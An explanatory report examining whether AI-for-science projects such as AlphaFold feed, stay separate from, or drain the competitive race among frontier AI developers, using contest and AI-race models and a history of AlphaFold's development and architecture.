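# AI-for-science projects and their effect on competition at the AI frontier

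## The question and the background it needs

AI-for-science projects are those whose stated purpose is scientific discovery with AI, whether a company, a laboratory or a government runs them. The best known is AlphaFold, which was built by Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. In October 2024 two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Moon (2026) reported in *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* that by July 2026 Google had broken up the AlphaFold team and was concentrating on Gemini, the family of models it uses to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

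A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a living thing. AlphaFold predicts that shape from the amino acid sequence. Its predictions take minutes or hours and give biologists a starting point for experiments that might otherwise have taken months or years, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

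Google's decision to dissolve the team behind AlphaFold, its most honoured piece of science, has at least three possible explanations. The prize may have already served its purpose by bringing Google attention, money and recruits that then went into Gemini. AlphaFold and Gemini may never have had much to do with each other. Or competition over general-purpose models may have become so demanding that it drew people away from the science. The break-up alone is consistent with all three, and it was less drastic than the headlines suggested. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the researchers had moved more than a year earlier, and Google still produces similar scientific models. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) leads with new versions of Gemini and ends with AlphaGenome 2, which predicts how DNA sequences and their variations affect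 particular human cell types.

### Narrow models, general-purpose models and scaling

AlphaFold is a narrow model, meaning an AI system for one kind of task. Self-driving cars are the standard example of narrow AI, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) excludes them from its scope because they are narrow. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that produce text, images, audio or other data and that people adapt to a wide range of uses. Most of the leading ones are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

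Kahn (2025), in *Five years on, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold*, points out that AlphaFold 2, the version that won the prize, relies on a Transformer, the same type of neural network that drives chatbots. The two differ in their training. Chatbot developers train the Transformer on text to predict a likely next word, while DeepMind trained its version on protein sequences, known protein structures, and information about which sequences seem to have evolved together. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes very well but cannot draft a letter or repair a computer program. Engineers may be able to apply lessons from one kind of model to the other, but improving AlphaFold does not itself improve Gemini.

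A science project can also run on a general-purpose model. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* describes how DeepMind now builds Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. Where such a project leads Google to improve Gemini itself, it is directly linked to general-purpose spending. Any link between AlphaFold and that spending has to be indirect, such as through reputation or the movement of staff.

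Scaling means making general-purpose models more capable by using more computing power (called "compute"), data and money. Training compute is counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, extrapolates to training runs of about 10^29 FLOP by 2030. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years of continuous running to do that much arithmetic, which implies a speed of roughly 10^18 operations a second.

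Leading AI models are expensive because developers generally have to multiply the compute of the previous model to get a clear improvement, so each generation tends to cost a multiple of the last. The computation runs on large numbers of specialised chips working in parallel, which need buildings, cooling and electricity. Epoch AI extrapolates that the clusters for training the leading models would cost over $100 billion by 2030 and draw gigawatts of power, where one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Developers also need compute to run the finished models for their users, and Epoch AI estimates that this takes an amount comparable to training. Many recent gains have come from letting a model work through intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more compute per answer.

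These are projections, and Google DeepMind commissioned the Epoch study, though its authors state that the conclusions are their own. They consider several things that could break the trend, including shortages of data or power and investors losing patience, and judge none of them likely to stop it before 2030. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious, and think it plausible that progress slows, continues or accelerates. They describe developers as betting that compute will stay important, backed by hundreds of billions of dollars of announced data centre investment.

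Narrow scientific models can be much smaller. CellGemma, which DeepMind released on 2 December 2026 to predict how human cells respond to drugs and other treatments, runs on a single workstation, according to RTTNews' *Google DeepMind Unveils CellGemma AI Model* (2026). Nobody runs the largest general-purpose models on a workstation. The comparison with a $100 billion cluster is loose, though, because it leaves out the computing needed to train CellGemma.

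### Frontier developers and the race between them

A frontier developer is a company training the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but sources define "frontier" differently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for training compute, and includes models at the limit of capability in specialised domains. AlphaFold 2 would plausibly have qualified in 2020. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) limits frontier AI to general-purpose models at or near the state of the art, and cites a 2025 Californian statute, Senate Bill 53, that sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations of training compute. Asking whether AlphaFold contributed to the frontier makes sense only under the second definition, because under the first it was already part of the frontier.

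In late 2026 the main frontier developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes the GPT models) and Google. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), all three released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November. The Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same period. A longer list would include xAI, Meta and one or two more Chinese laboratories.

AI companies' positions at the frontier change quickly. In August the head of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, said that Google's strongest released model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). By November Anthropic's own results table showed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Anthropic's newest model on one test of automation.

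A race is competition in which each developer speeds up because it fears that others will get ahead. Companies can compete without racing. Two bakers on the same street, for example, may each try to sell better or cheaper bread, but the one with fewer customers still makes a living, so neither has much reason to open a second shop before there is enough trade to support it. If the railway station then offers its only stall permanently to whichever baker is ready first, the two are in a race. Both borrow more than their sales justify, work through the night and put off the safety check on the new oven, mainly because the other might be ready first.

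Economists distinguish a technological race from other competition by how the rewards are divided. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) uses the term when the largest reward goes to the first company, and argues that companies in such a race will invest less in responsible development because speed is worth more to them. How much less depends on how close the race is and what each finishing position is worth. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the companies can all end up investing less in safety than they would like while their relative positions stay about the same.

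Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but both finish worse off than if both had held back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this picture, arguing that people overestimate the gains from winning and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a repeated game in which risky moves brought faster progress but a growing risk to the player making them. Each round after the fifth had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so players could not tell when the race would end. Falling behind led players to take more risks. A laboratory game is very different from competition between AI companies, but the result suggests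 that a developer's willingness to take risks depends on its position in the race as well as the size of the prize.

Much of the behaviour of frontier developers looks like a race in this sense. Google declared a "code red" in late 2022 after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and OpenAI declared its own in late 2025 when Gemini 3 pulled ahead. A DeepMind engineer explained their 60-hour weeks to Nolan by saying "it is a race". The pressure is uneven, though. The head of Artificial Analysis thought that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly had to win on model quality to survive, while Google could do very well without the best model because it had a cloud business, its own chips and its products.

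### The counterfactual

The question is whether scientific successes such as AlphaFold led to more money, compute and researchers going into general-purpose models than otherwise would have. Researchers' time matters because someone who works on proteins for five years is not working on language models during that time.

"What it would otherwise have been" is the counterfactual: what would have happened without the project in question. Let B be yearly spending on general-purpose models before AlphaFold 2 appeared, A the spending some years after, and C the spending in those same later years had there been no AlphaFold. The effect of AlphaFold is A − C. What anyone can look up is A − B, and the two are related as follows:

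A − B = (A − C) + (C − B)

The last term is the growth that would have come anyway. Anyone who concludes that AlphaFold raised spending because spending rose afterward is assuming that this term is zero. Suppose, using invented figures, that spending went from 10 to 40. If it would have reached 38 without AlphaFold, the project added 2. If it would have reached 45, because the protein researchers would have been building language models, the project reduced spending by 5, even though spending quadrupled after it.

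The growth term is probably large. Epoch AI finds that extrapolating existing trends has been a strong guide over the past decade, which began well before AlphaFold 2 in 2020. ChatGPT gave Google an urgent commercial reason to spend because the company feared for its search business. Revenue from general-purpose models has also grown, which lets developers pay for larger ones. Science projects may still have had an effect, but it cannot be identified from a rising total alone.

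AlphaFold's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. Protein prediction was an active field, and Scientific American credits Debora Marks's group at Harvard Medical School with approaches that helped lay the groundwork. If DeepMind had stayed out, someone else might have reached a similar result later, perhaps at a university. AI in general would then have gained some of the same prestige, but Google would not. So AlphaFold could have made a large difference to Google, in hiring or in standing with its parent company, Alphabet, while barely changing the industry's total spending. It could also have brought forward spending that was coming anyway, in which case the effect would be large in one year and gone a few years later.

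Nobody can observe C. Researchers can instead examine the reasons executives and investors gave for committing the money, the timing of those commitments, the careers of the people involved, and the spending of developers that had no major scientific success of their own, though all of this evidence is imperfect. The stated reasons are probably the least reliable, because a company whose researchers have just won a Nobel Prize has a strong incentive to mention it when explaining why it is building something else.

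### Why the answer matters

Many people think science is the best use of AI. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, told Kahn that science was "the perfect use case for AI", and AlphaFold 2 gives his view some support. More than 3.3 million people had used it by November 2025, most of its predictions are free, and researchers have applied it to problems from cholesterol to honeybee immunity. Its effect on drug discovery is still hard to measure. Anyone who wants to spread the benefits of AI widely will be inclined to promote projects like this one.

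If AI-for-science projects also intensify the race among frontier developers, promoting them does harm that is easy to overlook. Each success would bring more money and talent into a competition that pushes developers to take less care, and the people who celebrated the science would have unintentionally contributed to that. How much this matters would depend on how harmful the race is, which is a separate dispute. Competition can stimulate useful innovation under some conditions and reduce it under others. But a sponsor who never asks whether a project intensifies the race is in effect assuming that it does no harm in this way.

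If AI-for-science projects do not speed up the race at the AI frontier, they produce useful science for a small fraction of what a frontier model costs. If they draw effort away from the race, they are better still for anyone who wants it to slow down, since good researchers who work on enzymes are not working on the next general-purpose model. The practical advice may also differ between projects. A funder could find that supporting small, narrow models does almost nothing to speed up the race, while paying for scientists to use Gemini or Claude does a good deal more, because the fees go to a frontier developer.

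## How a scientific success could affect a race: three arguments and a model

A scientific success could affect the race among frontier developers through money, talent, prestige or government action. Money is the simplest channel. A project like AlphaFold can persuade investors or a company's board that AI research pays off, so they put more into general-purpose models. Researchers may join a company for its science and later work on its language models. Prestige, meaning reputation with customers, the press, possible recruits and officials, usually affects the race only through one of the other channels. Governments may offer public money, computing, contracts or lighter regulation because officials have come to see AI as a source of scientific strength.

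| Channel | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Investors or boards cite scientific results when they commit money to general-purpose models, and developers with such results raise more soon afterwards than similar developers without them | Developers with no scientific record raise as much, funding follows sales of chatbots and coding tools, or the new money goes to drug companies and narrow models |
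| Talent | Researchers join a company for its science, would not have come otherwise, and then move to general-purpose models | Recruits stay in science or leave for biology companies, and general-purpose teams hire from elsewhere |
| Prestige | Customers, recruits or officials take a narrow model's success as evidence about the same company's general-purpose models, and act on it | They admire the science but choose products and employers for other reasons |
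| Government action | Officials cite scientific results when they give general-purpose developers money, computing or legal relief | Programmes pay for narrow models, data and university researchers, or officials have military and trade reasons that would have been enough |

Comparing developers with and without a scientific record can miss a large effect. If AlphaFold made all of AI look more valuable, then xAI and Meta benefited along with Google, and the comparison would show no difference. Only the timing of investment could then reveal the effect, but ChatGPT came out two years after AlphaFold 2, so it is hard to tell which of them caused any later rise in investment.

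The movement of researchers is ambiguous for another reason. Suppose a protein researcher at Google moves to the Gemini team. If she joined Google for the science and would otherwise have stayed at a university, the science project has brought a new researcher into the race. If nobody takes over her old work, science has also lost a researcher. Both can be true of the same person, so counting transfers cannot show which effect is larger.

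### The argument that science feeds the race

Many investors and policymakers do not distinguish narrow models from general-purpose ones, since both are called AI. An investor who hears that AI has solved a decades-old problem in biology will more readily believe that a larger AI will cure cancer, and will pay more for a share in a company that promises to build one. Rival companies then have to raise more to keep up. Science is also the use of AI that people find hardest to object to, so it gives politicians a respectable reason to approve data centres that will mostly serve chatbots. If all this is right, a cheap narrow model could help bring in sums thousands of times larger than its cost.

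Nobody seems to have published this whole argument, but critics of the AI industry have published parts of it. *AI won't fix a broken system*, in The Biologist, describes AI leaders' promises to cure cancer and double the human lifespan as "justifying massive investment". *The Silicon Illusion*, in Tech Policy Press, criticizes a story that runs from Nobel Prizes to billion-dollar biotech investments and presents AI as already remaking science. Even sympathetic reviewers of *The AI Con*, a book attacking AI hype, cite AI's promise for research as a reason to keep developing it.

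These critics are mostly writing about promises, and a company can promise breakthroughs without having made one. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) collects several examples. Hassabis expects a "golden era" of discovery within ten years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, estimates that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Sam Altman of OpenAI has predicted that it will fix the climate and discover "all of physics". Only Hassabis had AlphaFold to point to, and the other two companies raised a great deal of money anyway. So the argument also depends on AlphaFold having made everyone's promises more believable to investors. That is plausible, but professional investors know the difference between a protein model and a chatbot, and they can look at revenue.

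The government channel has a similar gap. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of American AI companies, through investment, executive authority and a decision not to regulate. It attributes part of the problem to talk about AGI, which makes the race seem inevitable by suggesting that if one company does not build it, another will. If that argument had already convinced officials, a scientific success may have helped them justify their policies without changing them.

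### The argument that science is separate, or a substitute

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are too many independent countries and too little surveillance, but that people could change how fast each technology develops. His policy, differential technological development, is to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come before biological weapons.

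On this principle, AlphaFold seems clearly worth speeding up. But the principle doesn't specify which technologies to promote, and Bostrom thought superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) should be one of them. He acknowledged its dangers but thought humanity would have to face them eventually, and that a superintelligence could help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Someone who accepts both the principle and that classification would be pleased if AlphaFold sped up the race.

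Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, draws the line differently. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, last revised 2025) argues for closing the way to AGI and superintelligence and building what chapter 9, *Engineering the future*, calls "Tool AI", meaning AI that stays under human control and does not replace or compete with people. He thinks the danger comes from systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. Systems with only one of these properties trouble him least, and those with two need a lot of care. He counts DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as safe because it was extremely capable but narrow.

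Aguirre argues that, in science, narrow tools can deliver nearly everything people want from AGI. Physicists do not need an artificial physicist, since there are already plenty of human ones who would make good use of better tools. Some of the most capable systems, including those for scientific prediction, are narrow and need little computing. He puts AlphaFold's training compute at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer this way, which he calls "a real cost". But he considers rushing riskier than waiting, because a disaster could not be undone, while almost everyone could still have any benefit unique to AGI later, once people know how to build it safely. Most of the harm from waiting would fall on people who are seriously ill now.

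Even if Aguirre is right that tools can do the job, building them would not necessarily slow the race. Tools could slow it by substituting for general-purpose models and drawing money and people away from them, but they could also be separate from the race and leave it unchanged. Aguirre expects companies to redirect their resources to smaller and more specialised systems, but only after governments have limited the compute that anyone may use. In his account, the limit causes the shift and the tools make the limit easier to bear. Without a limit, a successful protein model gives OpenAI no reason to train a smaller chatbot. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026), he still argued for purpose-built tools alongside liability, access limits and international cooperation.

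Aguirre also notes that keeping tools separate is difficult, because pushing hard on any one of his three properties tends to increase the others. A task that looks narrow can also turn out to need broad knowledge, as with self-driving cars, which have to cope with whatever happens on a road. Predicting a protein's shape did not need such breadth, but planning a research programme in biology might, in which case the best tool could be a general-purpose model.

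He also wants the US government to fund AI for science through a partnership of the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. He prefers this to a "Manhattan project" for AGI. He thinks such a project would hardly speed up AGI, because money and effort are already near their maximum, and would mainly provoke a similar project in China. If he is right, a scientific success can add little through the money channel, and the government channel matters mostly because other countries respond.

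### The argument that the race drains science

*Do Not Disturb My Circles* (Dubach, 2026) takes its title from the supposed last words of Archimedes, who made war machines for Syracuse when he would rather have been doing geometry. Dubach thinks something similar happened to Hassabis, who has said he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer. Chatbots proved good enough to sell, the revenue attracted competitors, and the competition took researchers, computing and management attention that could have gone to science.

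Dubach argues that AI for science is limited by who works on what, and was never limited by money, since he estimates that AlphaFold 2 cost less than $1 million to train. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates took private-sector jobs in 2023, up from about 20 per cent two decades earlier. He says this shift has left drug programmes unstarted and materials undiscovered.

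Dubach rejects the obvious reply that the race supports the science because Alphabet's profits fund DeepMind, chatbots have drawn thousands of engineers into the field, and scientists can eventually use the new data centres. He says most of the new data centres are for answering chatbot users, and the new engineers know how to tune chatbots, while drug discovery needs people who know chemistry. Google's search business was already paying for DeepMind before the chatbot race began. He compares DeepMind to Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, whose scientists invented the transistor and won several Nobel Prizes. After a court settlement broke up the monopoly in 1984, the lab's research staff fell from about 1,300 to 500 by 2002.

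Bell Labs is good evidence that research suffers when a company loses a protected income, but it is weaker evidence about Google, which still has its search business. Some of Dubach's other evidence also fits his argument badly. People with AI doctorates started moving into companies long before ChatGPT, and company researchers built AlphaFold. Several of the achievements he lists for DeepMind, including AlphaGenome and a system that proposed millions of new crystal structures, came after ChatGPT. There might have been more of them otherwise, but he has no estimate of how many.

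### A contest for a prize

The economist Gordon Tullock described a simple contest in 1980 that makes it easier to see when each argument holds. Several rivals spend money to win a prize, and the losers do not get their money back. Each rival's chance of winning is its share of total spending, so a company that spends 30 against a rival's 10 has a 75 per cent chance. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys this model and others based on it.

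Let V be the value of the prize, x one rival's spending, and S the spending of all rivals together. The rival expects to gain

V × x/S − x

Spending one more unit raises its chance of winning by about (S − x)/S². It is worth spending more until V(S − x)/S² has fallen to 1, when the last unit brings in just what it costs. If there are n identical rivals, each spends the same amount, so S = nx, and solving for x gives

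x = V(n − 1)/n²

With a prize of 100 and two rivals, each spends 25. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so it expects to gain 25 after subtracting its spending. If both spent only 5, each would still have a 50 per cent chance and would expect to gain 45, but either could then do better by spending more.

Now suppose a scientific success makes winning the race more prestigious, and the added prestige is worth 20 to the winner. Each rival then spends 30. If the larger prize also attracts a third rival, each spends a little less, 26.7, but total spending rises from 60 to 80. The table gives these and a few other cases.

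| Case | Rivals | Prize | Each spends on the race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Prestige adds 20 for either winner | 2 | 120 | 30 | 60 |
| Prestige adds 20 for one rival only | 2 | 120 and 100 | 29.8 and 24.8 | 54.5 |
| A third rival enters, no prestige | 3 | 100 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| A third rival enters, with prestige | 3 | 120 | 26.7 | 80 |
| Budgets fixed at 25, each moves 5 to science | 2 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
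| New money pays for the science | 2 | 100 | 25 | 50 |

With these figures, a new rival adds more to the total than the prestige does, but the prestige would bring in a new rival only in some cases. A third rival expects to gain 11.1 when the prize is 100 and 13.3 when the prestige raises it to 120. A company whose next best project is worth 12 would therefore enter because of the prestige. A company whose next best project is worth 10 would enter even without it, and one whose next best project is worth 15 would stay out even with it.

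All the cases with prestige assume that a company can get it only by winning the general-purpose race. If a company can get the same prestige by making the best protein model, that is a separate prize, and each company still spends 25 on the race. Whether prestige can be won separately is the main difference between the argument that science feeds the race and the argument that it is separate. AlphaFold is a narrow model, so its prestige seems to belong to a separate prize, though part of it would have gone to the race if people took AlphaFold as a sign that general-purpose models would make the next discoveries.

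Whether budgets are fixed matters just as much. If each rival has exactly 25 to spend and both move 5 to a science project, their chances of winning are still equal, but each spends only 20 on the race. If the companies can instead borrow or raise the extra 5, the race loses nothing. Of the two main resources, money is probably less fixed over a year or two, since a successful company can raise more. The number of researchers who can lead a large AI project is much harder to increase, so a science project that employs several of them is more likely to slow the race than one that only costs money.

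Even with fixed budgets, the science project is hard to keep going. When both rivals are spending 20 on the race, a company that moves one unit from science back to the race raises its expected winnings from the prize of 100 by about 1.25. Unless the last unit of science brings it at least that much, the company will move people back to the race, even if its executives admire protein research. Its rival has the same incentive.

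Corchón also describes a version in which rivals choose between the contest and productive work, an idea from the economist Anne Krueger. Applied to science, this version makes the drain argument more precise than Dubach does. Suppose a research team can earn 25 by doing science. If the prize is 100, two teams enter the race, because each can expect to gain 25 there as well. If the prize rises to 225, a third team leaves science, since three rivals can now expect 25 each. Teams also leave if the prize stays the same but science becomes less rewarding. A success such as AlphaFold could cause this if it solved the most valuable problem suited to its method and left only lesser ones for the next team.

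### What racing does to safety

Tullock's contest is about spending, but most of the worry about an AI race is about safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds a rival winning.

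When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much capability matters relative to cutting corners. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, while five teams choose 0.2 and the chance is 80 per cent. If enmity falls by half, two teams take full precautions. So in this case, more teams and more enmity make disaster more likely. But adding teams makes disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

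In this model, prestige for the winner has the same effect as enmity, even between companies that get on well. Suppose a rival's success is worth half as much to a team as its own, so that e is 0.5. If a scientific success adds a quarter to the value of winning and nothing to the value of a rival's win, e rises to 0.6. With two teams and μ at 1, the chance of disaster rises from zero to about 17 per cent. Science could also reduce enmity. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest doing this by sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects, and a scientific project is one of the easier things for rivals to do together.

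Surprisingly, information increases the risk of disaster in the model. With μ and e at 1, two teams that know each other's capabilities face a 67 per cent chance of disaster, against 50 per cent when they know nothing. Rivals learn from a celebrated scientific result that a laboratory is good at AI, so in principle the result could lead them to take more risks. But skill at protein prediction is rather weak evidence of who will build the best general-purpose model.

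Later models add some of what this one leaves out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is divided among more firms, they put a larger share into speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. A scientific success that brought in new competitors could therefore have the opposite effect on safety from one that made existing firms richer.

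*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. Its model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, while a shared limit on research would extend it to 69. Most of the difference comes from the prize for finishing first, and a smaller part from each laboratory counting only its own share of the danger. This suggests that anything that changes the prize, including prestige, could matter a lot. But the 18 months and the high risk of catastrophe come from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. When Gan lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 per cent,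 competition's average share of the extra risk falls from 65 to 44 per cent.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so they cannot watch each other and respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep developing until each decides to stop, and once the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other does. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If they learn of it too slowly, they may continue until there is a disaster. This would mean that if a company moved its best researchers from general-purpose models to science, rivals would slow down only if they could see the move and believed it would last.

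People also compete harder than the theory predicts. Dickson et al. note that participants in laboratory versions of Tullock's contest routinely spend more than the formula predicts. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* were more likely to keep choosing the risky option after both sides had just chosen it, so a race can be hard to stop once it starts.

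The contest models omit two more things that matter for science projects. First, Tullock's basic contest treats spending as a pure cost of winning, whereas AI developers' spending also produces models that customers pay for. Corchón covers a version in which spending enlarges the prize. If each unit spent adds 0.2 to a prize of 100, two rivals spend 31.25 each instead of 25. Second, the contest models assume that effort goes to either science or the race, but some work counts towards both. Dubach includes AlphaEvolve among DeepMind's scientific achievements, and AlphaEvolve also found a way to make part of Gemini run faster.

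## 2016 to 2022: AlphaFold as a separate scientific project

AlphaFold grew out of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, too many for any computer to examine, so AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and searched only among those.

DeepMind could afford this kind of work because Google paid for it. According to Mint's *Why Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014*, DeepMind had no product or revenue when Google bought it for $650 million. Hassabis, its co-founder, had worked out that keeping up with the technology giants would take about $7 billion, and he was raising barely $10 million at a time. After the sale, DeepMind no longer had to impress venture investors, so a scientific success could bring it more money mainly by persuading Google's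 executives.

### Why DeepMind chose protein folding

In an interview for Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, Hassabis said the project began "roughly the day after" the team returned from Seoul. He was discussing DeepMind's next big project with David Silver, who had led AlphaGo, and wanted to move from games to "something really hard in science". He had considered protein folding a candidate since the 1990s, when biologist friends kept bringing it up.

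In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) say a problem suits AI if it has an enormous number of possible answers, enough data (or a simulator) to learn which answers are plausible, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein structure prediction fitted these criteria well. An average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, and over several decades biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures by experiment, which Hassabis calls "just about enough data". The system's predictions could be scored by how close they came to those structures. Hassabis also looks for problems whose solution opens up new areas of research. He set out these criteria about ten years after the decision to work on proteins, so they may be tidier than the reasoning at the time.

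John Moult, the biologist who co-founded the field's main competition, told Scientific American in August 2026 that he thinks DeepMind chose the problem because it could find out "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. A clear test would suit a prestige project, whose main return to its sponsor is reputation rather than revenue, but it would also suit any researcher who wanted to know whether the method worked.

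The same August 2026 article puts the start of the project in 2018, two years later than Hassabis does. But DeepMind first entered AlphaFold in a public competition in the summer of 2018, and it could hardly have started from nothing and won within a few months. DeepMind probably decided on the project in 2016 and first showed it publicly in 2018. Hassabis is not exact about the date either, since in the earlier interview he also spoke of "five or six years' worth of work" before the 2020 competition, which would put the start before the match in Seoul.

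### The CASP competition

The competition is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have recently solved, or will soon solve, but have not published. They give each team only the amino acid sequences. The teams submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental ones. Nobody can look up the answers, so CASP is a better test than a company's own results on data it has chosen.

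The usual score is the global distance test, or GDT. An assessor lays the predicted shape over the real one and calculates the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions, then averages the four percentages, so a perfect prediction scores 100. If a prediction places 60 per cent of a protein within 1 ångström, 80 per cent within 2, 90 per cent within 4 and 98 per cent within 8, it scores 82.

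CASP also uses z-scores to rank teams, which measure how many standard deviations a team's result on each protein is above or below the average team's. The organisers add these up over all the proteins, so a team's total depends on the number of proteins and how good the other teams were. Totals from different years are therefore not comparable.

*AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement in structure prediction from the mid-1990s to 2016, mostly on moderately difficult proteins, while the hardest ones stayed out of reach. The first AlphaFold entered in 2018. Bertoline and colleagues (2023) report in *Before and after AlphaFold2* that its z-scores totalled 52.8 on proteins with no known relative to copy from, against 36.6 for the second team. AlphaFold used a type of neural network common in image recognition to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids. A separate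 procedure then adjusted a model of the chain until it fitted those distances.

This was a clear win, but it did not solve the problem. Hassabis said that about six months later the team realised the first system would never be accurate enough for experimenters to use, and he told them to start again. For six months to a year, the new version was worse than the old one. DeepMind also brought in more biologists, chemists and biophysicists who had worked on protein folding.

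The new system, AlphaFold 2, won the 2020 competition by a much larger margin. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives totals of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the second team, led by David Baker of the University of Washington. (The review calls these sums of GDT scores, but they must be sums of z-scores, since the totals leave out values below minus two, and GDT scores cannot be negative.) *Exploiting Structural Modelling Tools to Explore Host-Translocated Effector Proteins* gives an average GDT of 85.1 in 2020, against a best of 65.7 in 2018. The proteins differed between the two years, so this comparison is only approximate.

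Biologists were impressed by how small AlphaFold 2's errors were. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, after leaving out the worst-placed 5 per cent of each protein. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold 2 was typically off by less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. On a larger set of structures published after its training data ended, its median error was 1.46 ångströms.

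### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold's input is a protein's amino acid sequence, written as a string of letters that each stand for one of the 20 common amino acids. Standard programs search large public databases, one covering about 2.2 billion protein sequences, for similar sequences from other species. They line up the matches in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each related protein and one column for each position in the chain.

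The alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. Suppose positions 12 and 87 touch in the folded protein, and opposite charges hold them together. If a mutation in some species reverses the charge at position 12, the protein may stop working unless position 87 changes too. Over millions of years, the two columns therefore tend to change together. A program that finds such pairs can predict which parts of the chain are probably close to each other in the folded protein, even if they are far apart in the sequence.

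AlphaFold 2 maintains two tables. The first is the alignment, and the second stores the network's current information about how each pair of positions is related in space. Both pass through 48 layers of a network that Jumper and colleagues call the Evoformer. Each layer uses attention, a method for calculating how much weight each item should give to every other item. The alignment is used to update the table of pairs, which in turn affects how the network processes the alignment.

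The Evoformer also uses the geometric fact that if position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. It therefore updates each pair of positions using the other two sides of every triangle that includes the pair. This steers the table towards distances that could all be true of a single three-dimensional structure.

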